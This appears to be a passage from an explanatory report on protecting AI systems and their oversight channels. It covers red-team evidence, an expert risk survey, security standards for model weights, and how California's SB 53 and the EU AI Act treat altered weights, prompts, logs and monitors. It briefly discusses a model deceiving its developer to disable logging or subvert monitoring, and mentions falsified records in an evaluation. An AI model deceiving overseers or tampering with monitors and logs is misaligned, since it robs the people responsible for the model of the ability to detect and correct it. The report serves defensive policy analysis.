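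It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it as research. The reviewers judged it by the stricter standard for a release decision, which would be harsh if it was only research. They praised DeepMind for publishing the safety case and said its gaps were typical of the field. They judged that the tests moderately support the claim that Gemini performs poorly on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities those tasks measure in real use.

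### Red-team tests of ordinary organisations

A red team can test whether weaknesses in a real network can be combined. *CISA Red Team Shares Key Findings to Improve Monitoring and Hardening of Networks* (2023) describes an attack that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) carried out at the request of a large organisation that runs critical infrastructure. Although the organisation had mature security, the team gained lasting access, moved between several sites and reached systems next to the most sensitive ones. Staff did not detect the team, even when it tried to provoke a response.

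Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, kept the team out of one sensitive system after earlier controls had failed. A second approver would protect Brackwell in much the same way. The team had a plan for reaching another sensitive system but ran out of time.

The test did not involve AI, but the weaknesses are familiar. Later in 2023, CISA and the US National Security Agency published a list of the ten most common misconfigurations in large networks, including poor separation of user and administrator rights, poor handling of credentials and too little internal monitoring. An AI developer's or operator's network can have all of these. The list does not show how often they occur together or lead to a serious break-in. CISA also publishes only some of its tests, and organisations that ask for one may differ from those that do not. This evidence shows that a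 well-run organisation can have a complete chain of weaknesses without noticing, but not what proportion of organisations do.

### A survey of 272 experts

Researchers sometimes ask experts for estimates when nobody has counted incidents. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In this method, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The researchers surveyed 272 people in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

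The survey covered 24 risks, including security vulnerabilities in AI systems, development tools and hardware that lead to unauthorised access, loss of data or manipulation of a system. About 38% of the panel, 103 people, claimed expertise in this risk. Experts estimated severity only for risks they said they knew about, by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm. The highest level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

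On average, the experts gave each of the 24 risks, including security vulnerabilities, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if companies and governments took sensible and affordable precautions. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, and an average can hide such disagreement. If 90 of 100 experts put the chance at 1% and the other ten put it at 41%, the average is 5%.

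The written comments are more useful for studying chains. One expert expected connected tools and agents to create openings for attack faster than companies could secure them, but thought that signed software, strong isolation and practice in responding to incidents would make the worst outcomes less likely, while smaller incidents would remain common. Another disagreed with the majority view that model developers are mainly responsible for security vulnerabilities, arguing that the flaws lie in the system around the model, which the company deploying it has to secure. Brackwell is in this situation, since the model's developer cannot repair Brackwell's one-approver rule.

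Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts they surveyed specialise in AI risk and are not proven forecasters. In earlier studies, specialists often gave extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records did. Some participants nominated themselves, and people worried about AI may be more willing to take part. Nearly four-fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America.

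The category is also too broad to answer the main question here, because it combines theft with alteration and does not distinguish one serious flaw from several minor ones. The survey shows what informed people worry about, why, and where they disagree, which can help a government decide what to investigate, but it cannot show how often small weaknesses form a chain. The experts answered before the intrusion at McKinsey and the attack on Hugging Face, and might answer differently now.

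### Security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* introduced the most widely used scale for AI developers' security. Its five levels rank companies by how capable an attacker they could hold off, and it focuses on theft. A company could protect its weights well against theft and still let one employee change a monitor's threshold.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, turn the highest level into detailed requirements, and their preliminary draft goes well beyond theft. It aims to protect the integrity and availability of models, research software and training data as well as their secrecy. Several of its controls would make unauthorised changes harder:

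- Two authorised people must approve critical operations on protected models.
- Only tested and signed code may run on the isolated computers that hold the weights, which the draft calls Weight Enclaves.
- Staff must hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it for poisoning before it enters the system.
- The chips that process the weights must resist and detect tampering.

The draft also addresses one kind of common-cause failure by requiring traffic between sites to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not defeat both.

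Even so, the draft's strongest safeguard works only against theft. It physically limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, even if every other measure fails. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need almost 12 days to copy a model of a trillion bytes. Someone who wants to alter the model has to send data in instead, and far less of it. At the same speed, the 128-kilobyte update described earlier would arrive in about an eighth of a second. Protection against alteration therefore depends on approvals, signatures and screening, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

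Version 0.1 focuses on requirements that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leaves most ordinary controls to existing high-security standards. It treats misaligned AI as a kind of insider threat but does not yet include measures specific to it. Outside the Weight Enclaves, AI-written experiments may run in confined environments without full human review. This is a reasonable compromise for research, but it depends heavily on the confinement, as OpenAI's package store shows.

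*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a hardware device that would detect tampering and stop attackers from extracting a model's weights, even if they controlled all the surrounding software. Such a device could strongly protect the weights, but a system prompt would presumably reach the model as ordinary input, so an intruder could change the prompt without tampering with the device.

### Reporting rules in California and the European Union

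Standards can make changes harder to hide from a company's own staff. Whether anyone else hears of them depends largely on reporting law. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of incident:

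- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by very large numbers of casualties or losses
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it

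The definition mentions weights but not system prompts, settings or logs. Even a backdoor in the weights would not count as the first kind unless someone was hurt. The law separately requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification. Outsiders can therefore read about the protections a company says it has, but may not be told if they fail.

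Only the fourth kind covers an attack on oversight before anyone is harmed, and it applies only if the model itself carries out the deception. It would not cover an employee who switched off the same monitor. Whether it covers the falsified records at OpenAI is a matter of judgement. ExploitGym was not designed to provoke deception, so the exception for tests may not apply. But a company could argue that small, obvious trials of falsification did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

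The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering oversight channels, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or credit. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee them, override their output and stop them. Article 15 requires them to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance, including by poisoning their training data. That term may not cover an engineer who changes a setting without permission, or the AI system itself. Article 12 also does not specify who must be prevented from editing the log.

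Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning the most capable ones, to protect those models against cyberattack and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, such as theft of its weights. The code's security commitment lists unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, but not alteration.

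The table applies these rules to a developer that both laws cover.

| Change | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder alters the weights | Reportable if someone dies or is injured | Reportable if a serious incident follows; probably also under the code if the breach is serious |
| Someone alters a system prompt | Reportable only if it leads to one of the listed incidents | Reportable if a serious incident follows; possibly under the code if an intruder did it |
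| An employee disables a log | Not reportable by itself | Not reportable by itself |
| A model deceives its developer to disable a log | Reportable if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Reportable if a serious incident follows; unclear under the code |

A practical reason to require reports only of serious harm is that companies change prompts and logging settings constantly, and a regulator that received a report of every mistake could easily miss the important ones. A rule could instead cover only changes that nobody authorised and that disabled or weakened an oversight channel, whether or not anyone was hurt. It would cover Brackwell's raised threshold, but would cover the altered Grok prompt of May 2025 only if the prompt contained safety instructions.

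Brackwell would currently have nothing to report under the provisions described here from either law, because it does not develop a frontier model and granting refunds on kitchen appliances is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses. Even a company these laws cover can report only what it discovers, so an intruder who deletes the log entry may also prevent the report.
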